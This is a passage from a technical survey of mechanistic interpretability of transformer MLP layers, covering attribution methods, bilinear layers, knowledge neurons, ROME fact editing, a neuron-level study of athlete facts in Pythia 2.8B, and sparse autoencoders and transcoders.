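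A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope while the inputs rise together from zero to their actual values. In both examples from the table, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, so each input scores ½. The scores add up to the correct total, but they are identical for the neuron that needs both inputs and the neuron that needs only one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) also describes the method as noisy on deep models and computationally intensive. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes in that paper, compared with one for the paper's preferred method, which holds each nonlinearity fixed at its current value.

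Gated MLP layers add another source of interaction between inputs, because each neuron multiplies two values computed from x. If a and b are each 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when both are 1, so it has an interaction contrast of 1 even without σ. Plain gradient attribution assigns the whole product to each factor, which counts the product twice, so Arora and colleagues halve the gradient at this step.

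The gate can even reverse an input's effect. In most gated models, σ is Swish, also called SiLU, which is slightly negative for negative inputs. When g·x is −1, σ(g·x) is about −0.27, so a feature that raises u·x by 1 and leaves g·x alone lowers the neuron's activation by 0.27. When g·x is positive, the same feature raises the activation. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) warns that an interpretation based only on a gated neuron's weights can therefore disagree with the neuron's effect on typical inputs.

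### Weights on two sides of a nonlinearity

Researchers can't multiply W_in and W_out into one readable matrix, as they can with a head's W_V and W_O, because the nonlinearity σ is applied between them. Consider a layer that takes a number x and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its input weights are 1 and −1, and both output weights are 1. Multiplying the two matrices gives 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, which would mean the output is always 0, but the layer actually computes the absolute value of x.

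For any one input, a ReLU layer acts as a single matrix, W_out·D(x)·W_in, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. But this matrix changes whenever a neuron switches on or off. Elhage and colleagues had analysed attention-only models by rewriting them without their intermediate activations, and they concluded that this approach would not work for MLP layers. They compared weights to the lines of a compiled program and activations to its variables, since a line makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables represent.

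Attention is nonlinear too, since raising one token's score lowers the attention weights of all the others. But this nonlinearity is in the attention pattern, which plays much the same role as D(x) and is far easier to inspect. For a ten-token prompt, the pattern contains 55 weights, each linking two positions in the text. The equivalent for one MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 entries per token, each for a neuron that also needs explaining.

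One matrix could still describe an MLP layer fairly well if σ made little difference in practice. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) tested this by replacing one layer at a time with the linear map that best matched its outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In GPT-2 Large, this raised perplexity by 0.4 to 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9% in a middle layer to 513% in the first. With a little further training, Balogh made five of GPT-2 Medium's 24 MLP layers linear at once without raising perplexity.

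MLP layers are thus often closer to linear than the ReLU examples suggest. However, an average over all tokens can hide the few that depend heavily on the nonlinearity, and a circuit study may be about those few. These tokens are also hard to predict. Balogh found that whether a token needed the nonlinearity depended much more on the context than on the token itself. Of the tokens that seemed to need it in one set of Wikipedia articles, 149 also appeared in another set, and only 47 of those still needed it there.

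### MLP layers that offset other components

Single ablations can also mislead because some MLP layers cancel part of what other components write. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks. Using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a particular athlete plays, they measured each attention and MLP layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the logit lens, and its total effect by ablation. In most layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect implied. They had expected it to do at least as much, since ablation also deprives later layers of information.

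To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all the others. When they ablated an attention layer, a later one sometimes took over its role, much as backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated.

Suppose that an attention layer raises the answer's logit by 3 and an MLP layer responds by lowering it by 2. The logit lens gives the attention layer a score of 3 because it measures only the layer's direct effect. Ablating the attention layer also removes the MLP layer's response, so the logit falls by only 1. Both scores are correct measurements of different effects. This cancellation doesn't require an interaction between inputs. An MLP layer that always removed two-thirds of what the attention layer wrote would be linear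 and would still make the scores differ.

In the middle layers of the model, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the direct effect of the ablated attention layer explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, and almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues point out that these MLP layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to the model's provisional answer. If so, top-activating examples would be a poor guide to their function. The study treated each layer as a unit, so it doesn't show which neurons are responsible.

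Cancellation also occurs without any intervention on the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive blocks add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each block's output tended to partly oppose that of the block before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. MLP layers seem to do most of the cancelling, since their outputs opposed those of both the preceding attention layer and the preceding MLP layer, while attention layers' outputs tended to agree with one another.

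A causal test on Llama 3.1 8B supports this. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one block's contribution, the next block opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the opposition weakened, and in some early blocks it turned into support. They suggest that a block writes several candidate features and the next block removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this. Either way, an accurate description of what one layer writes may describe something the next layer deletes. GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern, so circuit studies of GPT-2 may underestimate the problem in newer models.

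Individual neurons show a similar tendency. Oh and colleagues trained models without gates and compared the direction that activates each neuron with the direction it writes. In models with 405 million parameters, 83% of neurons wrote against the direction that activated them, up from half before training. Most of these neurons acted through the MLP layers of later blocks and hardly changed the logits directly, so the logit lens would not show what they do. The models that Gerstner and Schütze studied were more mixed, with many "enrichment" neurons that write along the direction that activates them. Gates may account for part of the difference, since Gerstner and Schütze worked from weights alone.

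### Models without the elementwise nonlinearity

If σ is what makes the weights of an MLP layer unreadable, removing it should help. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, tried this with bilinear MLP layers, which are gated layers without σ:

MLP(x) = W_down·((W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x))

Inputs to this layer still interact, but only in pairs. For any output direction r, the layer's output along r is

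r·MLP(x) = xᵀ·Q·x

where Q is a symmetric matrix that researchers can calculate from the weights alone. If two input features have directions d_a and d_b, their interaction contrast is 2·d_aᵀ·Q·d_b, regardless of what else x contains. In a ReLU layer, the contrast can change with the rest of the input, so researchers would have to measure it again for every text. For a bilinear layer they can look it up.

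Pearce and colleagues then rewrote Q as a weighted sum of squares:

xᵀ·Q·x = Σ_k λ_k·(q_k·x)²

The q_k are perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, and each λ_k determines how much its direction contributes. If only a few λ_k are large, their directions describe most of the computation.

They tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. The task was to classify images by whether they resembled a secret target (a particular handwritten "1") or its negative. Earlier researchers had solved the original puzzle by combining several methods with knowledge of the data and a hint. In a bilinear model trained on the same task, the most important eigenvector was a picture of the target, and it could be found without using any inputs.

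The researchers also found a small circuit in a language model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. One output feature promotes words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation. According to Q, features for words like "not" interact strongly with features that predict negative words, but neither kind does much alone. The layer achieves this with two eigenvectors whose weights are nearly equal and opposite, 0.62 and −0.66. If s is the strength of the predicted negative sentiment and n that of the negation, the computation is roughly

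(s + n)² − (s − n)² = 4·s·n

which is zero unless both are present. The two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked this example.

In a broader test on three language models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors predicted the activations of most output features with a correlation above 0.75, counting only inputs where the feature was active. But the result depended heavily on the sparse autoencoders that supplied the features. In the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely improved.

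These results only partly support the diagnosis. Removing σ lets researchers calculate exactly how a layer combines directions, but they still need to find out what the directions mean. The eigenvectors may be polysemantic, and people who train bilinear language models still find it hard to reverse-engineer even a single language task in them.

Bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than ordinary gated layers. In a model with about 30 million parameters, they reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for gated layers trained on the same amount of data. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished. *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (Riggs, 2026) found that the two performed about equally well in models with roughly 500 million parameters. Replacing softmax attention with a bilinear version as well required about 4% more data. Because of flaws in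 the comparison, Riggs puts the real difference anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better.

In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) tried to eliminate the drop in performance with a new activation function σ that keeps the eigenvectors approximately valid. They tested it only on small images and a four-layer story model. In the story model, the final loss was between 1.902 and 1.907 for all five activation functions, so the choice of function made little difference there.

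Researchers can check more than single layers when a model is built entirely from bilinear parts. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the weights to calculate how similar two whole models are as functions, without choosing test inputs. They trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. Their measure detected the change, which did not show up in comparisons on ordinary pictures. They have also tried the method on a two-layer language transformer.

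None of this applies directly to current models with ordinary gated layers. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) classes bilinear MLPs as a way to impose a structure that researchers can then analyse. Researchers would first have to convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) by gradually removing σ during further training on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept σ during the same training, and the gap was still shrinking.

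## Facts stored across many neurons and layers

Bilinear layers let researchers calculate how any two inputs combine, but a single fact may depend on thousands of neurons in several layers. Facts make a good test case because each has one right answer, which can rarely be worked out from general rules. Researchers have looked for where a model stores a given fact, first in single neurons, then in single layers, and then across several layers.

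### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied the base version of BERT, which has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons and fills in blanks in a text. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a blank, and scored every neuron at the position of the blank with integrated gradients. Because they varied one neuron at a time, the score is simply

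score_i = P(a_i) − P(0)

where P(a) is the probability of the right answer when neuron i has activation a. It measures the probability lost by setting that one neuron to zero.

They did this for 27,738 facts, each phrased in about nine ways. A neuron that matters for only one phrasing may be responding to the wording, so they kept only neurons that scored highly on roughly 70% of the phrasings. This left 4.1 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

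Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect.

The neurons contribute to the answer, but the answer keeps most of its probability without them. The figure of about four neurons also partly results from the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the 70% threshold until the average was between two and five. When they rewrote these neurons' output weights to replace facts, the new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34% of cases.

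Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered" can modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to track which words usually appear with plural nouns, and this only roughly matches the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases.

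Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights hold patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge. That is partly a matter of definition, but their grammar result points to a weakness in the search. The search ranks neurons by how much they raise the probability of one word at the position where the model must produce it, so we should expect it to find neurons that promote that word, whether the word names a capital or agrees with a noun. The model may have retrieved the fact earlier, at another position.

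### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every position in the prompt. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the normal run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer wrongly. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector to its normal value. The vector's indirect effect is

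indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects of adding noise and then restoring activations over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When they held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values, restoring the residual stream at the earliest layers no longer helped. They hypothesized that middle MLP layers retrieve the subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt.

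To test the hypothesis, they tried to rewrite facts in a single MLP layer. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats W_out as a memory whose keys are activation patterns across the whole layer. Let k be the layer's activations at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. Let v be an output that makes the model answer "Paris", which they find by optimisation. ROME replaces W_out with

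W_out + (v − W_out·k)·(C⁻¹·k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹·k)ᵀ·k)

where C records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, and including C limits the damage to other memories. In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time.

ROME is far more reliable than editing knowledge neurons. It adjusts the output weights of nearly all 6,400 neurons in the layer at once, each by an amount that depends on the pattern k, so it doesn't show what any one neuron does.

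The edits are also closely tied to wording. Niu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it gave Rome as the capital of Canada, but the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. These failures make sense if particular words activate the memory, since "Ottawa" and "tooth pain" produce different keys from the ones the edits changed. ROME therefore changes much less than what we would normally call a fact.

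### Editing facts away from where tracing locates them

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. Tracing located many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that researchers usually edit. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success with

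rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

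One reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. The choice of layer still predicted editing success far better than the tracing results did, and adding the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

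Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers can store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think tracing shows where a model's internal vectors carry information about the answer, but that is a different question from where an edit will work. This matters for functional analysis because researchers often test a component's supposed role by editing it. A successful edit shows that the component can supply the new fact, but the old one may have come from somewhere else. Their tracing also couldn't isolate a single layer, because they restored five neighbouring layers at a time.

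### Early MLP layers and late attention heads

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information about a fact reaches the last position of a prompt. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier tokens, in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

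By that point, the vector at the subject's last token contains much more than the name. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose to almost 50% in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". When they used the average of the subject's token embeddings instead, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J.

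Ablating ten attention or MLP layers at a time showed that this "subject enrichment" came mainly from early MLP layers. Attention heads in upper layers then extracted the answer in about 70% of cases, and their weights often contained the mapping from subject to answer.

The account is much more specific about the heads than about the MLP layers. Researchers can check a head's mapping directly in its weights, as Elhelo and Geva later did for many relations. Enrichment describes what a group of MLP layers adds, but not how those layers recognise Iron Man or which neurons add "Marvel". The roles of MLP layers and attention may also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-style models but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

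In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai and colleagues propose that the last step is additive. They found that heads which extract an athlete's sport do so even when the prompt asks for something else. The relation seems to separately raise the logits of all answers of the right type. Suppose that "Michael Jordan" raises the logits of "basketball" and "Chicago" by 2 each, while "plays the sport of" raises those of "basketball", "baseball" and "football" by 2 each. Only "basketball" rises by 4, although no single component combines the person with the question. In that case, each contribution may be easy to describe, but a researcher who examines only one won't see why the model gives the right answer.

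### Fifteen hundred athletes and three sports

None of these studies explains how the MLP layers turn a name into facts. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried to explain this neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding* (2023). They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, an example about golf followed by prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". From a larger list, they chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. These 1,500 probably include some athletes whose sport the model only guessed.

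The team first removed as much of the model as possible. A few attention heads had most of the direct effect on the answer, most importantly head 16.20, which reads from the last token of the name. The team multiplied this head's W_OV by the unembedding vectors of the three sports to get a simple classifier. When this classifier replaced everything from block 16 onward, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

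The classifier could already read the sport with about 90% accuracy after layer 6. Removing the text before the name and ablating attention from block 2 onward each made little difference. With both changes, accuracy at layer 6 was 85%. For two-token names, the team could also replace the input with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last name.

They were left with MLPs 2 to 6, about 50,000 neurons in total. Given only the sum of the two name vectors, these layers identified the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes, compared with about 33% for guessing. They had reduced the attention part of the circuit to a small matrix that can be calculated from the weights, and they now used it to study the MLP layers.

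The MLP layers have to respond to combinations of names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, but this says nothing about a Michael Duncan. If a neuron with input weights w reads the sum of the two name vectors, then

w·(Michael + Jordan) + w·(Tim + Duncan) = w·(Michael + Duncan) + w·(Tim + Jordan)

If both terms on the left exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. A neuron that responds to both players therefore also responds to at least one of the wrong combinations. The Google DeepMind team tested two explanations of how the model overcomes this limitation.

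### Lookup in a single step

According to the "single-step detokenization" hypothesis, each neuron recognises many athletes directly from their names and adds everything the model has stored about them. A neuron that responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan also responds to Tim Jordan. Other neurons respond to different sets of athletes, so when their outputs are added together, the right facts are reinforced and the errors mostly cancel. One layer could do all this, so the five layers should work in parallel without using one another's results.

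The team tested this by ablating the connection between each pair of MLP layers while leaving both layers' outputs to the rest of the model intact. Performance dropped considerably, especially when they ablated connections from MLP 2, so later layers use earlier layers' outputs. This evidence is not decisive, because MLP 2 might merely change every name vector in some fixed way that later layers depend on.

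The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model gets right and ablated each neuron in turn. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The one exception was a moderate correlation between the effects on two facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympics. Different neurons therefore seem to supply different facts, at least for Jordan.

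In the most direct test, the team looked for neurons that combine the first name with the last. They measured this with the interaction contrast, which is positive when a neuron responds more strongly to "Michael Jordan" than its separate responses to "Michael" and "Jordan" would predict. They calculated the contrast before and after each neuron's nonlinearity. If the contrast was present before the nonlinearity, an earlier neuron had combined the names, and this one was only passing the result on. They then weighted each neuron's own addition to the contrast by how strongly the neuron writes to head 16.20.

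If single-step lookup were correct, these direct contributions would account for the whole combined effect on the sport, but their median share was about 23%. Most of the combining typically happened in neurons whose outputs passed through other neurons before reaching the head.

The figure depends on many choices, such as how to treat neurons with a negative contrast before the nonlinearity, and the team warns against relying too much on such a complicated measure. But they got similar results with other reasonable choices, and all three tests are evidence against single-step lookup.

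### Hashing the name first

The other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", divides the work between layers. Early layers turn each full name into a vector almost perpendicular to that of every other name, even one that shares a token with it. Later neurons can then respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without responding to Tim Jordan. In its pure form, hashing uses no knowledge of real athletes, so the team could check whether the early layers were free of it:

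| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The sport is unreadable until lookup begins | Accuracy rises fairly smoothly from 50%, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
| MLP layers treat known and unknown names alike | MLP outputs are larger for known names |
| MLP layers break the equality between sums of names | They go 60 to 70% of the way, compared with 20 to 40% when their weights are shuffled |

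Only the last result supports the hypothesis, and any nonlinear layer would break the equality to some extent. But the comparison with shuffled weights suggests that training strengthened the effect. The strict version of hash and lookup is false, but the team thinks a looser version may be partly true, in which early layers mostly separate names but also add some information about the sport. They found this version extremely hard to refute because almost any gradual improvement across layers would fit it.

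### The baseball neuron

One neuron, number 6045 in MLP 5, did have a recognisable role. If we pick a baseball player and an athlete from another sport at random, the baseball player activates it more strongly 89% of the time. The neuron raises the logit of "baseball" and lowers that of "football" through head 16.20. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284.

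This neuron partly amplifies signals that earlier neurons have already detected. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.46, so it resembles the "enrichment" neurons that Gerstner and Schütze described. When the team removed the part of its input that overlapped with its own output and with the directions for baseball, it still ranked a baseball player higher 83% of the time. It therefore also picks up evidence that is not yet a general baseball signal.

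They also looked for information specific to each player by removing everything in a player's vector that the other athletes' vectors could account for. The neuron then ranked baseball players higher 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. But if the vectors are noisy, this procedure could leave in some of the shared baseball signal, so the team no longer counts the result as evidence for lookup.

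"Baseball neuron" is also a poor description of how the neuron behaves on general text. It was active in news about baseball and, to some extent, cricket, but on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to part of "goalkeeping". The team didn't investigate whether these have anything in common. Even a perfect description would explain only one of about 50,000 neurons. It would show what this neuron contributes to the answer for baseball players, but not how the model recognises each player.

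### Whether memorisation leaves anything to interpret

The Google DeepMind team concluded that they had mostly failed to explain the lookup, and argued in their next post that there may be little to explain. They distinguished microfeatures, which apply to one example or a few closely related ones, from macrofeatures, which many examples share. "Is LeBron James" is a microfeature, and "first name is George" is a macrofeature. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature of the input helps with the answer, because if one did, the model could generalise from it.

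Circuit research normally explains a computation by finding meaningful intermediate steps. An image classifier may detect edges before it detects objects, and edges are useful in many images. A model that only memorises has no reason to compute anything of this kind. For a fixed list of names, each neuron still has an exact description, such as

3·(is LeBron James) + 1·(is Aaron Judge) + …

with one term for every athlete. The network's output is a sum of such tables. This interpretation is always available, but it tells us no more than running the model on every name.

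This argument explains why looking for a theme in each neuron might fail, but it doesn't show that memorised facts must be unreadable. A network with one neuron per athlete would also be memorising, and it would be easy to interpret. The argument needs a further premise, that nothing in training favours such a tidy arrangement over a messy one. That premise is plausible when neurons are scarce, but it rests on claims about training and efficiency, not on the definition of memorisation.

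The definition also excludes features that depend on the answer itself, such as "plays baseball". But the baseball neuron in MLP 5 works with such a feature, and later components use its output. A partial answer can be a meaningful intermediate step when several layers build up the answer.

The researchers raise another difficulty: few real tasks are pure memorisation. The sum of the name vectors already gives the athlete's sport with 50% accuracy, and the name's cultural origin may help too. One fact can also predict another, as an athlete's team predicts the sport. The model may store such regularities in a readable form and memorise only the exceptions.

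Neurons might also combine in a structured way, even if no single neuron has a meaning. For instance, each might make a weak, independent prediction, with the model adding these predictions up. The team considers this possible but sees no efficient way to search through hypotheses of this kind. With only 1,500 athletes and 50,000 neurons, many different explanations would fit the same data.

### Efficient storage and readable neurons

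The theoretical study *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence that language models store facts at close to the best possible rate. To be able to store any assignment of F answers to F subjects, a model needs a number of parameters at least proportional to F·log F, or log F per fact. Using one neuron per fact takes far more parameters than this. In a plain MLP layer with Pythia 2.8B's residual stream of 2,560 numbers, each neuron has 5,120 weights, while for a million facts the base-2 logarithm of F is about 20. Constant factors also matter, but the gap is large.

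Garcia and colleagues designed an MLP layer that does reach the optimal rate when the vectors for subjects and answers are well spread out. It is a bilinear layer with random values in W_up and W_gate. A subject with vector k produces the activations

φ(k) = (W_up·k) ⊙ (W_gate·k)

and the output matrix is a sum over all the facts:

W_down = Σ_i v_i·φ(k_i)ᵀ

where v_i is the answer for subject k_i. For subject j, the layer returns

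Σ_i v_i·(φ(k_i)·φ(k_j))

The term for the right answer is large because it contains the dot product of φ(k_j) with itself, and the other terms are small because different subjects produce nearly perpendicular activations. The layer can produce the right output as long as the small terms don't add up to more than the large one.

Every neuron in this design helps store every fact. Its input weights are random and its output weights mix all the stored answers, so top-activating examples and the logit lens would reveal nothing useful about it. Yet the three formulas above describe the whole layer. If real MLP layers worked this way, researchers could understand the storage method completely and still be unable to label any individual neuron.

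Garcia and colleagues did not test whether they do. Their experiments used artificial facts and one-layer transformers, and they left pretrained models to future work. MLP layers that learned the facts by ordinary training also needed only a sixth to a tenth as many parameters as the best version of the design, so training may well find a different arrangement. Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this general kind. Like the table of athletes for each neuron, this result is not evidence about how a particular layer works, because it holds for almost any layer.

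*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a different solution, in which the MLP layer stores no facts. A person's embedding contains the sum of vectors for their birthplace, occupation and language, and the layer selects the one relevant to the prompt. For N subjects and R relations, the number of embedding dimensions needed is proportional only to R·log N, and the layer can be small.

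To see whether training finds this solution, they trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. They then froze the MLP layer, invented new facts, and built new subject embeddings that contained them. The frozen layer retrieved many of the new facts without further training, so it had learned a general way of selecting answers. Changing one attribute in an embedding changed the model's answer about that attribute and mostly left its other answers unchanged. An MLP layer of this kind would be fairly easy to describe, because its function doesn't depend on which facts the model has learned.

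For pretrained models, the evidence is only correlational. In five language models with up to about 14 billion parameters, Ravfogel and colleagues could read attributes from the vector at a subject's last token with a linear method. In three of the models, they repeated this on facts from Wikipedia that the model gets right. At the best layer, the method gave the correct answer 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This shows that the vector contains the attributes in a simple form, but not that an MLP layer selects among them. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads do most of the selecting, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that heads can do it without any MLP layer.

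The attributes were also much easier to read in the middle layers than in the embeddings. A name like Michael Jordan has no embedding of its own, so earlier components have to build the vector that contains his sport. The work on enrichment and on athletes indicates that early MLP layers do most of this building. The selection step could then be as simple as the theory predicts, while the earlier lookup would remain as hard to read as Google DeepMind found it.

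## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders as replacement units

The Google DeepMind team had about 50,000 neurons to explain and found a recognisable role for only one. If neurons are the wrong units for describing an MLP layer, researchers can train a second network to find better ones. Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct a layer's activations, and transcoders learn to predict the layer's output from its input. Both usually have many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active on any token, so each can specialise. Researchers call these units features and the collection a dictionary, although a learned feature may not match anything the model represents.

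### Sparse autoencoders

Given a vector of activations x, a sparse autoencoder computes

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i·(x − b) + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x)·d_i

The encoder vector e_i determines how active feature i is, and the decoder vector d_i is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training sets these vectors and the constants b and c_i by minimising

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ_i f_i(x)

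The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The example with six features on four neurons shows how this can undo superposition. Feature A added 1 to the activations of neurons 1 and 2, so we can give it the decoder vector (1, 1, 0, 0) and the activation

f_A = ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 1)

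f_A is 1 when A occurs alone and 0 when any other feature occurs alone. The other five autoencoder features, built in the same way, are 0 when A occurs alone. One unit now responds only to A, whereas both of A's neurons also responded to other features. The autoencoder still fails when A and C occur together, because f_E and f_F also become active. A stronger method could separate this case, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, preferred the simple network, partly because a stronger one might find features that the model cannot use.

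"Towards Monosemanticity" describes sparse autoencoders trained on 8 billion MLP activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the paper analyzes one with 4,096 in detail. Even in this tiny model, the typical neuron was hard to interpret. For example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The typical feature was interpretable, and several features had specific effects on the output without corresponding to any neuron.

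*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports similar results from automated tests. Language models predicted the activity of autoencoder features from descriptions much better than that of neurons, even when only the most active neurons in a layer were counted. But the model being studied does not necessarily use a feature that is easy to interpret, and Bricken and colleagues never found a satisfactory overall measure of whether an autoencoder was working.

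They had first tried to train models without superposition, as the SoLU researchers did. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, neurons remained polysemantic. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron, and four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can assign probability 1 to the correct token when A is present, but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. An autoencoder's squared error does not necessarily have this bias, which is one reason to look for features after training.

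### From representation to computation

A sparse autoencoder can show which features are present before and after an MLP layer, but not how the layer computes one set from the other. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a feature after the layer. An ablation can confirm this on one text, but it doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do.

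Gradients have the same limitation, because the gradient of the later feature's activation with respect to the earlier one's depends on every neuron in the layer and so changes with the text. Averaging it over many texts gives a general figure, but one that doesn't describe any particular text.

A transcoder avoids the neurons by learning the whole step from the layer's input x to its output:

z_i(x) = ReLU(e_i·x + c_i)

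TC(x) = b + Σ_i z_i(x)·d_i

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·Σ_i z_i(x)

The formulas are almost the same as before, but the encoder now takes the MLP layer's input and the decoder is trained to reproduce the layer's output. A transcoder is itself an MLP layer, wider than the original and with far fewer units active at once.

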